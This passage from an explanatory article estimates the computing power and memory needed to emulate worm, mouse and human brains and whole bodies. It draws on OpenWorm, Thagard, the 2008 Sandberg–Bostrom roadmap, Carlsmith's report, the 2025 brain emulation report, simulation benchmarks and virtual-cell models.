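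For decades, the only way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was to attach an electrode to it, which is practical for about three neurons at once. Dalrymple planned to use light to activate neurons in living worms thousands of times and record the effects. In 2011 he put the odds of a complete functional simulation by 2020 at 99.8%. He left the project in 2012 and later said that $1 million of initial funding would have kept it going, according to *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2021 review of the field's lack of progress. Larson said in 2011 that methods existed for telling excitatory from inhibitory synapses, but that government agencies had little interest in paying to use them on the worm.

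OpenWorm is still short of money. It had more than 90 contributors in 2018 but no central source of funding. In 2026 John White, who led the 1986 mapping, gave the project his share of the Wiley Prize. Larson says in *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm* that the gift will pay for updating an online map of the worm and for student travel.

The measuring tools have improved more than the funding. Microscopes can now record calcium, a sign of neural activity, throughout the worm's brain in real time. Researchers have also activated neurons with light and measured how other neurons responded, covering more than 10,000 pairs. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they are not connected to. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) argues that methods for mapping and controlling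 neurons now make it possible to model the worm's whole nervous system from the bottom up.

The difficulty with the models that use simple neurons is that many different sets of connection strengths can produce the same crawling, and nobody can tell which set is right without recordings from living worms. A lack of computing power cannot explain these models' failure. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says ordinary consumer hardware easily meets the worm's memory and computing needs, and the figures from Rosen and colleagues support this for the neurons. Searching for the unknown connection strengths by trial and error would also be practical. At the speed Rosen and colleagues measured, one Loihi 2 chip could complete a million test runs of ten simulated seconds each in about ten days.

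Even so, if Larson's worst case is correct, modellers will run short of computing power once they have the data, because the amounts in the lower half of the table are out of reach. Better recordings could help to show whether the worst case is correct. If a model with simple neurons, fitted to data from thousands of worms, still failed to predict how new worms respond, that would be the first good evidence that simulations have to include the interior of the cells.

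## From cell to brain: estimates for brain emulation

Nobody yet knows whether a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons has to include the interior of each cell. The computing power needed to simulate the human brain's 86 billion neurons depends almost entirely on the same question. Published estimates for the brain range from about 10^13 to 10^43 FLOP/s. Uncertainty about the number of neurons explains less than one of those thirty powers of ten. The rest comes from how much of each neuron's interior the estimate includes and how often a program has to update it.

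### Proteins as processors

The philosopher Thagard (2002), in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, argued that the usual estimates were far too low because they counted only neurons and their connections. He was replying to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had calculated the brain's speed as

> 10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

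Thagard pointed out that much smaller parts of the brain can compute. An enzyme can switch a protein on by attaching a phosphate group to it, and one active enzyme can activate hundreds of other molecules. He estimated that a cell contains about a billion proteins and proposed counting each as a processor. He gave the total for the brain as "a billion times 100 billion, or 10^17", but the correct product is 10^20.

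He then turned to hormones, which let a neuron influence cells that it has no direct connection to. He did not know how many neurons one hormone-releasing neuron can affect, but supposed that it might be a million. His final figure, 10^23 calculations per second, appears to be 10^17 proteins multiplied by this million. The result has no rate in it, because neither number is per second. It also applies a guess about neurons to proteins. With the multiplication corrected and Kurzweil's 200 calculations per second included, the same method gives

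> 10^20 proteins × 10^6 connections × 200 per second = 2 × 10^28 calculations per second

The brain does not have enough energy for that many operations if each one erases information. It uses about 20 watts, a fifth of the body's total. At the Landauer limit, 20 watts can erase 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Thagard's published figure is 15 times that limit, and the corrected figure is three million times it. A more realistic estimate is based on the energy of ATP. If half of the 20 watts reaches ATP, the brain performs about 10^20 ATP-driven operations per second, or roughly one per second for each protein, so most proteins cannot be using ATP to switch hundreds of times a second.

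A simulation also doesn't need the factor of a million for hormones. A hormone in the blood reaches all its target cells at about the same concentration, so a program can store that concentration once and use it for every neuron. Updating 100 hormones once a second, at 10 FLOP per neuron for each hormone, takes about 10^14 FLOP/s.

Thagard was less committed to the number than later citations suggest. He acknowledged that counting every protein as a processor might not be legitimate, and his main claim, that the brain's chemistry affects how it thinks, does not depend on the arithmetic.

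### The 2008 roadmap

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the cost separately for different levels of detail. Their 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (not the 2021 review with the same title), followed a workshop with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. It lists eleven levels, most of which add something to the one before. It gives no FLOP/s figures for the two coarsest levels, which treat whole brain regions as units, or for the finest, which includes quantum effects. The other eight are:

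| Level | What the program tracks | FLOP/s | Bytes of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 |
| 4 | The spikes of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 8 × 10^15 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10^22 | 10^16 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of 100 small molecules in each compartment | 10^25 | 10^18 |
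| 7 | Also protein concentrations and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^19 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^20 |
| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10^30 | 10^21 |
| 10 | Every molecule separately | 10^43 | 3 × 10^26 |

A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals to another, and a compartment is a short stretch of a neuron that the model treats as having a single voltage. The range usually quoted from the roadmap, 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, covers levels 3 to 9 and excludes simulating single molecules.

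Each FLOP/s figure is the product of the number of items tracked, the FLOP needed to update one item, and the number of updates per second. Level 4 has 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates per second, which gives 10^19 FLOP/s, but the roadmap lists 10^18. Level 5 has 10^15 compartments, 1,000 FLOP per update and 10,000 updates per second, which gives the listed 10^22. However, the roadmap describes the 1,000 FLOP as the amount needed per millisecond, which would give 10^21. Sandberg and Bostrom present these numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates, and errors of this size matter little across such a wide range.

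The figures for levels 6 to 9 have a more serious problem. They assume that updating the concentration of one protein takes 1,000 FLOP and that the program does so at least 10,000 times a second. Neurons need time steps that short for their electrical signals, but the amount of a protein in a compartment usually changes over minutes or hours. Suppose the program updated the 10^19 concentrations of level 7 once a second at 10 FLOP each:

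> 10^19 × 10 × 1 = 10^20 FLOP/s

Level 7 would then need only 1% more computing power than level 5, instead of 10,000 times as much. Some signalling reactions take milliseconds and would still need short time steps, so the real saving would be smaller. The memory requirement would stay at 10^19 bytes, enough to fill about 35 million AI chips with 288 gigabytes each.

The level of detail an emulation needs depends on what physicists call scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour does not depend on the details of small-scale events, so a model can leave them out. Engineers can predict how the light in a laser builds up without following each atom, but predicting turbulence in a fluid requires simulating its small eddies too. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation at some level between the atom and the whole organ, and they say that emulation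 is infeasible if it does not.

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected the cut-off to be at levels 4 to 6, which the roadmap estimates would require 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two thought a coarser model might be enough. Two others thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, but later ones could mostly use level 4 or 5 once researchers had learned what to leave out.

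The roadmap also forecast when a machine for each level would cost a million dollars. For level 4 it gave 2019 if supercomputer trends continued, or 2042 if trends in ordinary computers did. The 2019 date was much too early. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that reached 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 2024, is in a class of machines that typically cost about $600 million.

### Matching what the brain can do

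In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith instead asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, whether or not the computer works in the same way. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

The mechanistic method estimates the cost of modelling the brain's signals in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Carlsmith starts from how often signals cross synapses:

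> 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The result is well below the roadmap's estimate for level 4, mainly because the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second or less, rather than every millisecond.

The functional method estimates the computing power needed to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. Robotics researcher Hans Moravec, for example, compared the retina with image-processing programs and arrived at about 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, and neuroscientists are unsure what the visual cortex, the other common comparison, is computing. Some newer neural-network models of retinal cells also suggest higher estimates.

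For an upper bound, Carlsmith uses the limit method, which allows one FLOP for each bit that the brain's 20 watts could erase at the Landauer limit, or at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Fields and Levin's figures for single neurons add up to nearly the same total, about 5 × 10^21, because they also divide power by the Landauer limit. Carlsmith thinks the brain is unlikely to exceed this bound, though he does not consider it proven.

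The communication method would infer computing capacity from how much data moves around the brain. He describes it only briefly, to encourage others to work on it.

Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a collection of such estimates, includes the similar view that machines with 10^15 FLOP/s already exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. Carlsmith warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low numbers. His figures also assume that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs.

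He gives slow processes such as gene expression little weight because a change that takes minutes or hours needs few updates per second, so it adds little to a total dominated by fast signals. A rough calculation supports this. Updating the amounts of 20,000 proteins once a second takes 2 × 10^5 FLOP/s per cell, or 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s for all the brain's neurons, which is within his range. Updating them once a minute takes 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. But these figures assume that only the total amount of each protein in a neuron matters. If the program has to track the proteins separately in 1,000 compartments of each neuron, the once-a-second figure rises to 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a hundred times the top of his range.

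Matching a brain's performance is a much less demanding standard than emulating it. Sandberg and Bostrom require an emulation of an individual brain to keep most of that person's memories and skills, and to behave more like the original than like any other brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but it would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary never mentions. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

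Language models also do many of the brain's verbal tasks with relatively little computing power. A model that uses 10^11 parameters for each word fragment needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per fragment, or 10^13 FLOP/s at 50 fragments a second, which is the bottom of Carlsmith's range. But such a model doesn't control a body, and this figure is no guide to the computing power needed to reproduce one person's neurons.

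### Operations per neuron and synapse

The 2025 report estimates the computing power needed for emulation by counting the operations in the equations neuroscientists use. The simplest common model of a spiking neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire, stores one voltage that rises with incoming signals, leaks away, and resets after each spike. It takes 4 to 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model adds equations for the opening and closing of ion channels, and takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP per simulated millisecond. Dividing the neuron into compartments multiplies the number of operations, since each compartment has its own channels. Some models have thousands of compartments, although two to five may be enough for many purposes.

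The report works out two scenarios. The cheaper one uses integrate-and-fire neurons with simple synapses. The other uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments, and synapses that weaken or strengthen for up to a few seconds after use. For a mouse, these come to 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, including its synapses. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so

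> 7 × 10^7 neurons × 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s = 2 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s
>
> 7 × 10^7 neurons × 15 to 30 kilobytes = 1 to 2 terabytes

The arithmetic would take less than a third of an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, but the data would fill the memory of four to eight of the newer chips, which have 288 gigabytes each.

Applying the same figures to the human brain gives

> 8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s = 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s
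>
> 8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 15 to 30 kilobytes = 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes

A separate estimate agrees on the memory. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* counts 170 trillion synapses in a human brain, which at about 100 bits each take up roughly 2 petabytes (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, written for newcomers by Schons, one of the report's lead authors, gives rounder figures for each neuron of 1 to 10 million operations per second and 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory. For the human brain, that would be 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second and 0.09 to 9 petabytes.

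These totals are for an event-driven program, which does work at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Most brain simulators update every synapse at every step, typically 10,000 times per simulated second. Even at one FLOP per update, 170 trillion synapses would take 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, 5 to 65 times the totals above. The event-driven approach saves less computation when many neurons fire at once, and it is hard to apply to Hodgkin–Huxley neurons because their voltages change continuously.

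Memory limits a human-scale simulation more than arithmetic does. At 16-bit precision, between 30 and 340 H100s could do the event-driven arithmetic, but storing the brain's state would take 4,500 to 9,000 of the larger chips. Memory has grown more slowly than processing power for decades. El Capitan has about 42,000 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading machine of 2004, but only 540 times the memory. Connections between chips have also lagged, with their speed growing only 1.4-fold every two years while peak FLOP/s tripled.

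Neither scenario would meet the report's own definition of a minimal brain emulation, which requires lasting changes in the connections between neurons, several interacting systems of chemical modulation, and a body. The scenarios leave out all three, so the simulated brain could not form new long-term memories. The report calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" for this reason, and says that highly detailed models could need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

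It nevertheless suggests that real-time emulation of a human brain may be feasible in the not-too-distant future, if simulation software improves enough. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* more cautiously estimates that it is a few decades away. The hardware for the report's two scenarios already exists, so any delay would come mostly from collecting the data and learning which details matter.

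### What simulations have cost in practice

Fruit flies are the largest animals for which researchers have both a complete wiring diagram of the brain and a working model based on it. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 neurons with integrate-and-fire equations. At the report's rate of 4 to 40 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, the neurons alone need at most about 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s, and Schons says that a modern laptop can comfortably run a brain of this size. The model correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. But its neurons fire only when the model is stimulated, whereas many neurons in a living fly fire all the time. As of the 2025 report, nobody had simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron active at its normal resting level.

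Detailed neurons take far more computing power to simulate. The Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, built its models of rat cortex from neurons with many compartments and realistic ion channels. In 2012 the project reported that its simulation of a single column of cortex, with about 10,000 neurons, ran roughly 300 times slower than real time. Its largest recent model, released in 2024, has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Because the team had no wiring diagram for this piece of cortex, they placed connections where the branches of neurons came close together, then removed some until the density of synapses matched measurements. The model can therefore at best represent a typical piece of rat cortex and cannot emulate any particular rat's.

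In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated the whole mouse cortex in a resting state on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* reports almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, with detail below the level of the single cell. By the report's count for five-compartment neurons, 10 million neurons need about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of Fugaku's speed of 4 × 10^17. That count excludes finer detail inside each neuron and the traffic between processors, both of which add to the load.

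The only models on the scale of the human brain use simple neurons. Japanese researchers simulated the 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum in 2021. A group led by the mathematician Jianfeng Feng at Fudan University later simulated all 86 billion neurons of the brain on 14,012 GPUs. According to Schons, simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, 120 times slower than real time.

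That slowdown is a useful test of the FLOP-based estimates. Each GPU handled about 6 million neurons. At 0.3 million FLOP/s per neuron, this should need about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a small fraction of a data-centre GPU's capacity, so the model should have run in real time. Schons attributes the slowness to the connections between GPUs. If the work could be split perfectly, running in real time would require 1.7 million GPUs, but adding GPUs also adds traffic between them, so a bigger cluster of the same kind might not help much.

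Feng's team based the wiring on an MRI scan of Feng's brain. Such scans cannot show single neurons, so the team guessed the connections between individual cells to fit the overall pattern. A brain scan predicted from the model's spikes correlated moderately with his real scans. The run showed that a computer can hold and update 86 billion simple neurons, but not that those neurons behave like Feng's.

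### Does molecular detail affect behaviour?

There is strong evidence that chemistry matters. Thagard lists brain signals with very different speeds. Electrical synapses pass a signal in microseconds and fast chemical synapses in under two milliseconds, while slower chemical synapses act over seconds. Neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that spread beyond the synapse, can have effects for hours or days. Nitric oxide, a gas, diffuses from one neuron to its neighbours without a synapse. Glia, the brain's supporting cells, can release a transmitter that makes nearby neurons fire.

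These signals affect behaviour. Antidepressants that keep serotonin in the synapse longer can change a person's mood, and caffeine helps people solve problems by blocking an inhibitory transmitter. Mood in turn affects judgement. People with damage to the links between the brain's reasoning and emotional areas make poor decisions, though their verbal and mathematical skills are intact. Thagard concedes that little direct evidence ties the highest forms of reasoning to particular transmitters, and links them through emotion instead.

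However, none of this shows that a simulation must follow molecules. If a drug raises the concentration of serotonin throughout the brain, a program can represent that concentration with one number that adjusts the strength of certain synapses. Thagard himself did not think models of the mind have to be molecular. He compared them to maps, which need different amounts of detail for different purposes.

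Adding chemical signals in this form would be cheap. Biologists have identified 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain. Storing 850 concentrations for every neuron in a human brain and updating each once a second at 10 FLOP would take

> 8.6 × 10^10 × 850 × 10 = 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s

which is at most a few percent of the total for the electrical signals. The memory would be 3.4 kilobytes per neuron, compared with 15 to 30 for the rest. Measuring these signals is much harder, because neuroscientists have reliable sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the brain's chemical modulators.

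A better argument for finer detail is that small events can have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed. They also note that a network of only three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting state grow into completely different behaviour. If one neuron can change a decision, so can a few molecules that determine whether it fires.

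One reply to the argument from chaos is that the brain itself is noisy. The release of transmitter at a synapse is partly random, so a brain would not behave identically if it could live through the same moment twice. An emulation therefore only has to stay within the range of things the original might have done. A program can draw random numbers with the right statistics without simulating the molecules that cause the randomness. This answers the argument as long as the omitted details are noise. It does not cover molecules that store information, such as the proteins that keep a synapse strong after learning.

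Several results suggest that simple models are enough for some purposes. The fly model correctly identified feeding and grooming circuits without including ion channels, chemical modulators or glia. In 2025 Wang and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. It predicted how individual neurons would respond to films outside its training data, although its own units had no biological detail. Data on a neuron's structure may also substitute for some measurements of its chemistry. Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, so a microscope image might replace a count of the synapse's receptors.

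Simple models have succeeded mostly on reflexes and responses that last seconds or minutes, in brains that are not learning. The evidence that chemistry matters comes mostly from moods, drugs and learning, which take minutes to days. An electrical model could therefore predict a brain's next few seconds and still fail to predict its next week. An emulation meant to remain the same person would need to be accurate over the longer period, and no model has come close to that.

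Larson would include every detail until someone shows that it can safely be left out. To find out which details can be omitted, the 2025 report proposes collecting wiring, activity and molecular measurements from the same individual worms, fish and flies, building detailed models, and then removing one kind of detail at a time. Researchers would also have to stimulate neurons and compare the responses, because many different model settings can fit ordinary activity, as with the worm.

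On present evidence, the proteins at each synapse are the most plausible molecular detail that an emulation would need, because lasting memories depend on them. Suppose a program tracked the amounts of 1,000 molecules at each of 170 trillion synapses, using four bytes and 10 FLOP per second for each:

> 1.7 × 10^14 × 1,000 × 10 = 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s
>
> 1.7 × 10^14 × 1,000 × 4 = 7 × 10^17 bytes

The required computing speed is within LineShine's headline speed and far below the roadmap's estimates of 10^26 FLOP/s for proteins and 10^43 for single molecules. The simulation would need the memory of 2.4 million of the largest AI chips. Filling that memory with real data is even further off, because microscopists can so far map only a little over 20 kinds of protein in the same piece of mouse brain.

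## From cell to body: the assumptions in the multiplication

The brain's neurons make up only about 0.2% of the cells in a human body. To estimate a total for the whole body, one can multiply the figure for a single cell by 36 trillion, the number of cells in the body, or by 7 trillion, the number with a nucleus. Few of the researchers calculated this total themselves, so most of the totals in this table are extrapolations from their methods.

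| What the estimate counts | Per cell per second | Human body per second | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits through one signalling pathway (Nałęcz-Jawecki and colleagues) | 0.002 | cannot be added up | Biology |
| Bases copied, one enzyme per base (Landenmark and colleagues) | 2 × 10^11 | 10^24 | Biology |
| Bases copied, 90,000 enzymes (BioNumbers) | 3 × 10^6 | at most 2 × 10^19 | Biology |
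| Amino acids added, measured in people | 3 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^19 | Biology |
| Bits to specify a bacterium, divided by building time (Zhirnov and Cavin) | 4 × 10^7 | not applicable | Biology |
| ATP-driven operations (Sarpeshkar) | 10^7 | 10^21 | Biology |
| Bits erased at the Landauer limit (Fields and Levin) | 5 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^22 | Biology, upper limit |
| Bio-ops, recalculated (Lloyd and Reilly) | 2 × 10^5 to 2 × 10^7 | 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 | Biology |
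| Photon emissions (Kurian) | 10^15 | 7 × 10^27 | Biology, upper limit |
| Each cell as a simple unit, one update a minute (Breitwieser and colleagues) | 300 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP | Simulation cost |
| The number of each kind of molecule (Karr's group) | 10^12 to 10^16 FLOP | 10^25 to 10^29 FLOP | Simulation cost |
| Molecules on a fine grid (Thornburg and colleagues) | 2 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^34 FLOP | Simulation cost |
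| The position of every protein (Build a Cell) | 4 × 10^20 FLOP | 10^34 FLOP | Simulation cost |
| Every atom (White) | 2.5 × 10^33 FLOP | 10^47 FLOP | Simulation cost |

The biological totals lie between about 10^19 and 2 × 10^22 per second, excluding Landenmark and colleagues' overestimate and Kurian's theoretical maximum. The computing requirements for simulation span 31 powers of ten because they describe very different programs.

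### Differences between cell types

Red blood cells and platelets account for 29 trillion of the 36 trillion cells, and they do very little. A red blood cell breaks down just enough sugar to make about 40,000 ATP molecules per second. Neurons use far more energy:

> 20 watts ÷ 8.6 × 10^10 neurons = 230 picowatts per neuron
>
> 100 watts ÷ 3.6 × 10^13 cells = 2.8 picowatts per average cell

The energy figure for a neuron includes its share of the energy used by the brain's supporting cells. If half of the total goes into making ATP, the neuron makes about 1.4 billion ATP molecules per second, roughly 35,000 times as many as a red blood cell. A body in which every cell used as much energy as a neuron would need 8,400 watts.

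The mix of cell types hardly affects estimates based on the whole body's power use or mass, such as Sarpeshkar's and the atomic estimate. The computing power needed to model genes falls by a factor of five if the program skips cells without a nucleus. The largest error would come from giving every cell a neuron's electrical model. At 4 million FLOP/s each, 36 trillion cells would need 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, about 420 times as much as the brain's 86 billion neurons.

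Counting cells underestimates the computing power needed to simulate muscle. The body has fewer than 1.4 × 10^8 skeletal muscle fibres, but together they weigh about 22 kilograms. An average fibre therefore weighs at least 160 micrograms, as much as 130,000 average cells. It can be several centimetres long and has many nuclei, so a single simple unit represents it badly. Splitting each fibre into 1,000 segments would add 1.4 × 10^11 units, only 0.4% of the body's cell count.

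### Interactions between cells

Multiplying by the number of cells also treats each cell as if it lived alone. In a body, cells push on their neighbours, exchange chemicals with the surrounding fluid and respond to hormones in the blood. Round assumptions give a rough idea of what these interactions add:

| Interaction | Assumptions | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Forces between touching cells | 4 × 10^13 contacts, 100 FLOP each, once a minute | 7 × 10^13 |
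| Chemicals diffusing between cells | 10 chemicals in boxes 20 micrometres wide, 15 updates a second, 10 FLOP each | 10^16 |
| Response to hormones | 100 hormones in each nucleated cell, one update a second, 10 FLOP each | 7 × 10^15 |
| Blood flow | 5 litres in boxes 0.1 millimetres wide, 10,000 updates a second, 200 FLOP each | 10^16 |

The simple-unit estimate already includes the forces between cells. The other three rows add about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, three times the computing power needed for the units themselves.

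Finer resolution raises these figures steeply. A simulation with boxes one micrometre wide, small enough to show differences around a single cell, would need 8,000 times as many boxes. The program would also have to update each box 400 times as often, because diffusion time grows with the square of the distance. Together, these changes would increase the diffusion row 3.2 million-fold, to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

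Simulating mechanics can require just as much computing power. A pressure wave travels through tissue at around 1,500 metres per second and crosses a 20-micrometre cell in 13 nanoseconds. A program that followed these waves would need 75 million updates a second, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP/s for the contacts alone. Tissue modellers avoid this by assuming that the forces on each cell balance almost instantly, which works for slow growth but not for fast events such as a blow to the head.

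The computing power needed is close to proportional to the number of cells only when the program models their interiors, since even the lowest estimate for counting molecules is 10^25 FLOP/s. When cells are modeled as simple units, most of the computation can go into the interactions between them. The brain is an extreme case, because an average neuron has about 2,000 synapses, and the synapses take up most of the memory.

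### How many FLOP one reaction takes

It is tempting to read Sarpeshkar's 10^21 operations per second as 10^21 FLOP/s. Counting the arithmetic for a single reaction shows how far apart these can be. In the stochastic simulation algorithm, which simulates reactions one at a time, a model with 10,000 possible reactions needs roughly the following for each event:

- 50 FLOP to draw two random numbers and calculate the waiting time
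- 14 comparisons to pick the reaction, if the program stores the rates in a tree
- 5 FLOP to change the numbers of molecules
- 50 FLOP to recalculate the rates of about 10 reactions that use those molecules
- 140 FLOP to update the tree

That comes to about 250 FLOP per reaction, so 10^21 reactions per second would take 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP/s. Real programs need a faster machine than this figure implies. A processor capable of 10^10 FLOP/s that handles only a million reactions per second could do 10,000 FLOP in the time each reaction takes, but it spends most of that time fetching data.

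Other methods give completely different conversion rates. A nucleated human cell performs about 1.4 × 10^8 ATP-driven operations per second, so dividing the cost of simulating the cell by that number gives:

| Method | FLOP per ATP-driven operation |
|---|---|
| Concentrations only, 10,000 reaction rates updated 1,000 times a second | 0.7 |
| Each reaction separately | 250 |
| The position of every protein | 3 × 10^12 |
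| Every atom | 2 × 10^25 |

The first method can use less than one FLOP per event because a single update covers every occurrence of a reaction during the step. It would take about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell. The lowest figure extrapolated from Karr's whole-cell model is 10,000 times higher, partly because that model does much more than update concentrations and partly because the figure counts every calculation the processor could have done during the run. Estimates that count only the arithmetic in the equations tend to be too low because they leave out the processor capacity that goes unused.

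### When memory and communication set the limit

*Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, Blue Brain Project, 2020) compares three published neuron models, measuring how much data their simulations move as well as how much they calculate. Two of the models treat a neuron as a single point, and the third includes its branches. In the simpler point model, each spike adds a fixed current. In the other two models, a synapse's effect depends on the neuron's voltage, so the program has to recalculate it at every step.

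They counted the operations by hand for one neuron over one simulated second, with incoming signals at a rate of one per second:

| | Point neuron, simple synapses | Point neuron, voltage-dependent synapses | Detailed neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 2.3 × 10^5 | 1.7 × 10^7 | 8.5 × 10^9 |
| Data moved | 1 megabyte | 130 megabytes | 31 gigabytes |
| FLOP per byte moved | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 270 kilobytes | 10 kilobytes | 2.9 megabytes |

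The amount of arithmetic differs by a factor of nearly 40,000 across the three models, but all of them do only a fraction of a FLOP for each byte they move. Modern chips are better suited to work that does many FLOPs per byte. With memory that delivers 8 terabytes per second, these models could use at most about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. An H100 can do about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s on ordinary 32-bit numbers, so even with that memory, which is faster than its own, at least 96% of its arithmetic capacity would go unused.

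Scaling the detailed neuron up to the human brain makes the difference concrete:

> 8.6 × 10^10 × 8.5 × 10^9 FLOP = 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 12 million H100s
>
> 8.6 × 10^10 × 31 gigabytes = 2.7 × 10^21 bytes per second, or 330 million chips at 8 terabytes per second

For the simplest model, the arithmetic needs about 330 chips and the data movement needs about 11,000. An estimate in FLOP/s alone would therefore understate the number of chips about thirtyfold in both cases.

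Programmers can reduce memory traffic by advancing one neuron several steps while its data is still in the processor's small, fast cache. This works only if the neuron doesn't need input from other neurons during those steps. In the middle model, neurons exchange spikes at every step, so this method doesn't reduce the traffic.

Spreading the work over many processors introduces another limit, network latency, which is the delay before a message starts to arrive. Cremonesi and Schürmann found that latency was the main limit for all three models at large scales, and that the amount of data in the messages never was. Beyond a certain number of processors, adding more made the simulation slower. They concluded that fast simulations of whole brains on general-purpose supercomputers were unlikely in the near future and that the field needed specially designed hardware. They expected a GPU to be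 seven to nine times faster than their reference machine, an ordinary Intel processor, but to face the same kinds of bottleneck. Their analysis did not include learning.

According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Feng's simulation of 86 billion neurons ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time at firing rates from 7 to 30 spikes per second. Its speed varied less than twofold across a roughly fourfold range of firing rates, so much of the time must have gone to work that does not depend on spikes. Newer chips will not necessarily help, because memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold every two years, much more slowly than peak FLOP/s.

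When a simulation fills a chip's memory, the speed of reading that memory limits how often the simulation can update. A chip with 288 gigabytes of memory that reads 8 terabytes per second needs 36 milliseconds to read everything once, so it can update its whole state at most 28 times a second. A body of simple units that update once per minute is far below that limit. At 1,000 updates per second, the same body would need 36 times as many chips as it needs to store its state, and each chip's memory would be mostly empty.

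### Replacing the interior with a surrogate

Most of the computing estimates in the first table assume that a program must reproduce what happens inside each cell. A surrogate model instead uses a formula that needs less computing power, fitted to the recorded inputs and outputs of a detailed model or an experiment.

The middle model in Cremonesi and Schürmann's comparison is a surrogate of this kind. Its builders replaced each detailed neuron with a single point that responds to input in a similar way. This cut the arithmetic 500-fold and the memory nearly 300-fold. But the surrogate covers only electrical behaviour, so it could not show how a neuron would respond to a drug that changes the activity of its genes.

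For other kinds of cell, nobody has a detailed model good enough to copy, so researchers train surrogates directly on experimental data. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) defines an AI virtual cell as a model that predicts how a cell's state changes after an intervention. The training data often come from Perturb-seq, in which biologists switch off or boost chosen genes in a large pool of cells, then read the RNA in each cell to see how the activity of thousands of other genes has changed.

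Hand-built models remain the alternative for simple organisms. The Century of Biology's *What Are Virtual Cells?* reports that Markus Covert, who led the first whole-cell model with Karr, thinks the *E. coli* version is approaching the point where no specialist could reliably tell its output from the results of a matching experiment. The timeline for human cells is much less certain.

### How well virtual cells predict

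In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven learned models on human leukaemia cells in which biologists had boosted two genes at once. All seven had larger errors than a baseline that added up the changes caused by each gene alone. None was better at finding pairs of genes with a surprising joint effect than a formula that always predicted no change.

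They also tested the models on single genes left out of training. The baseline was the average response to disturbing the other genes, and no deep-learning model consistently beat it. Pretraining on experiments that had disturbed genes helped more than pretraining on large collections of undisturbed cells, which helped very little.

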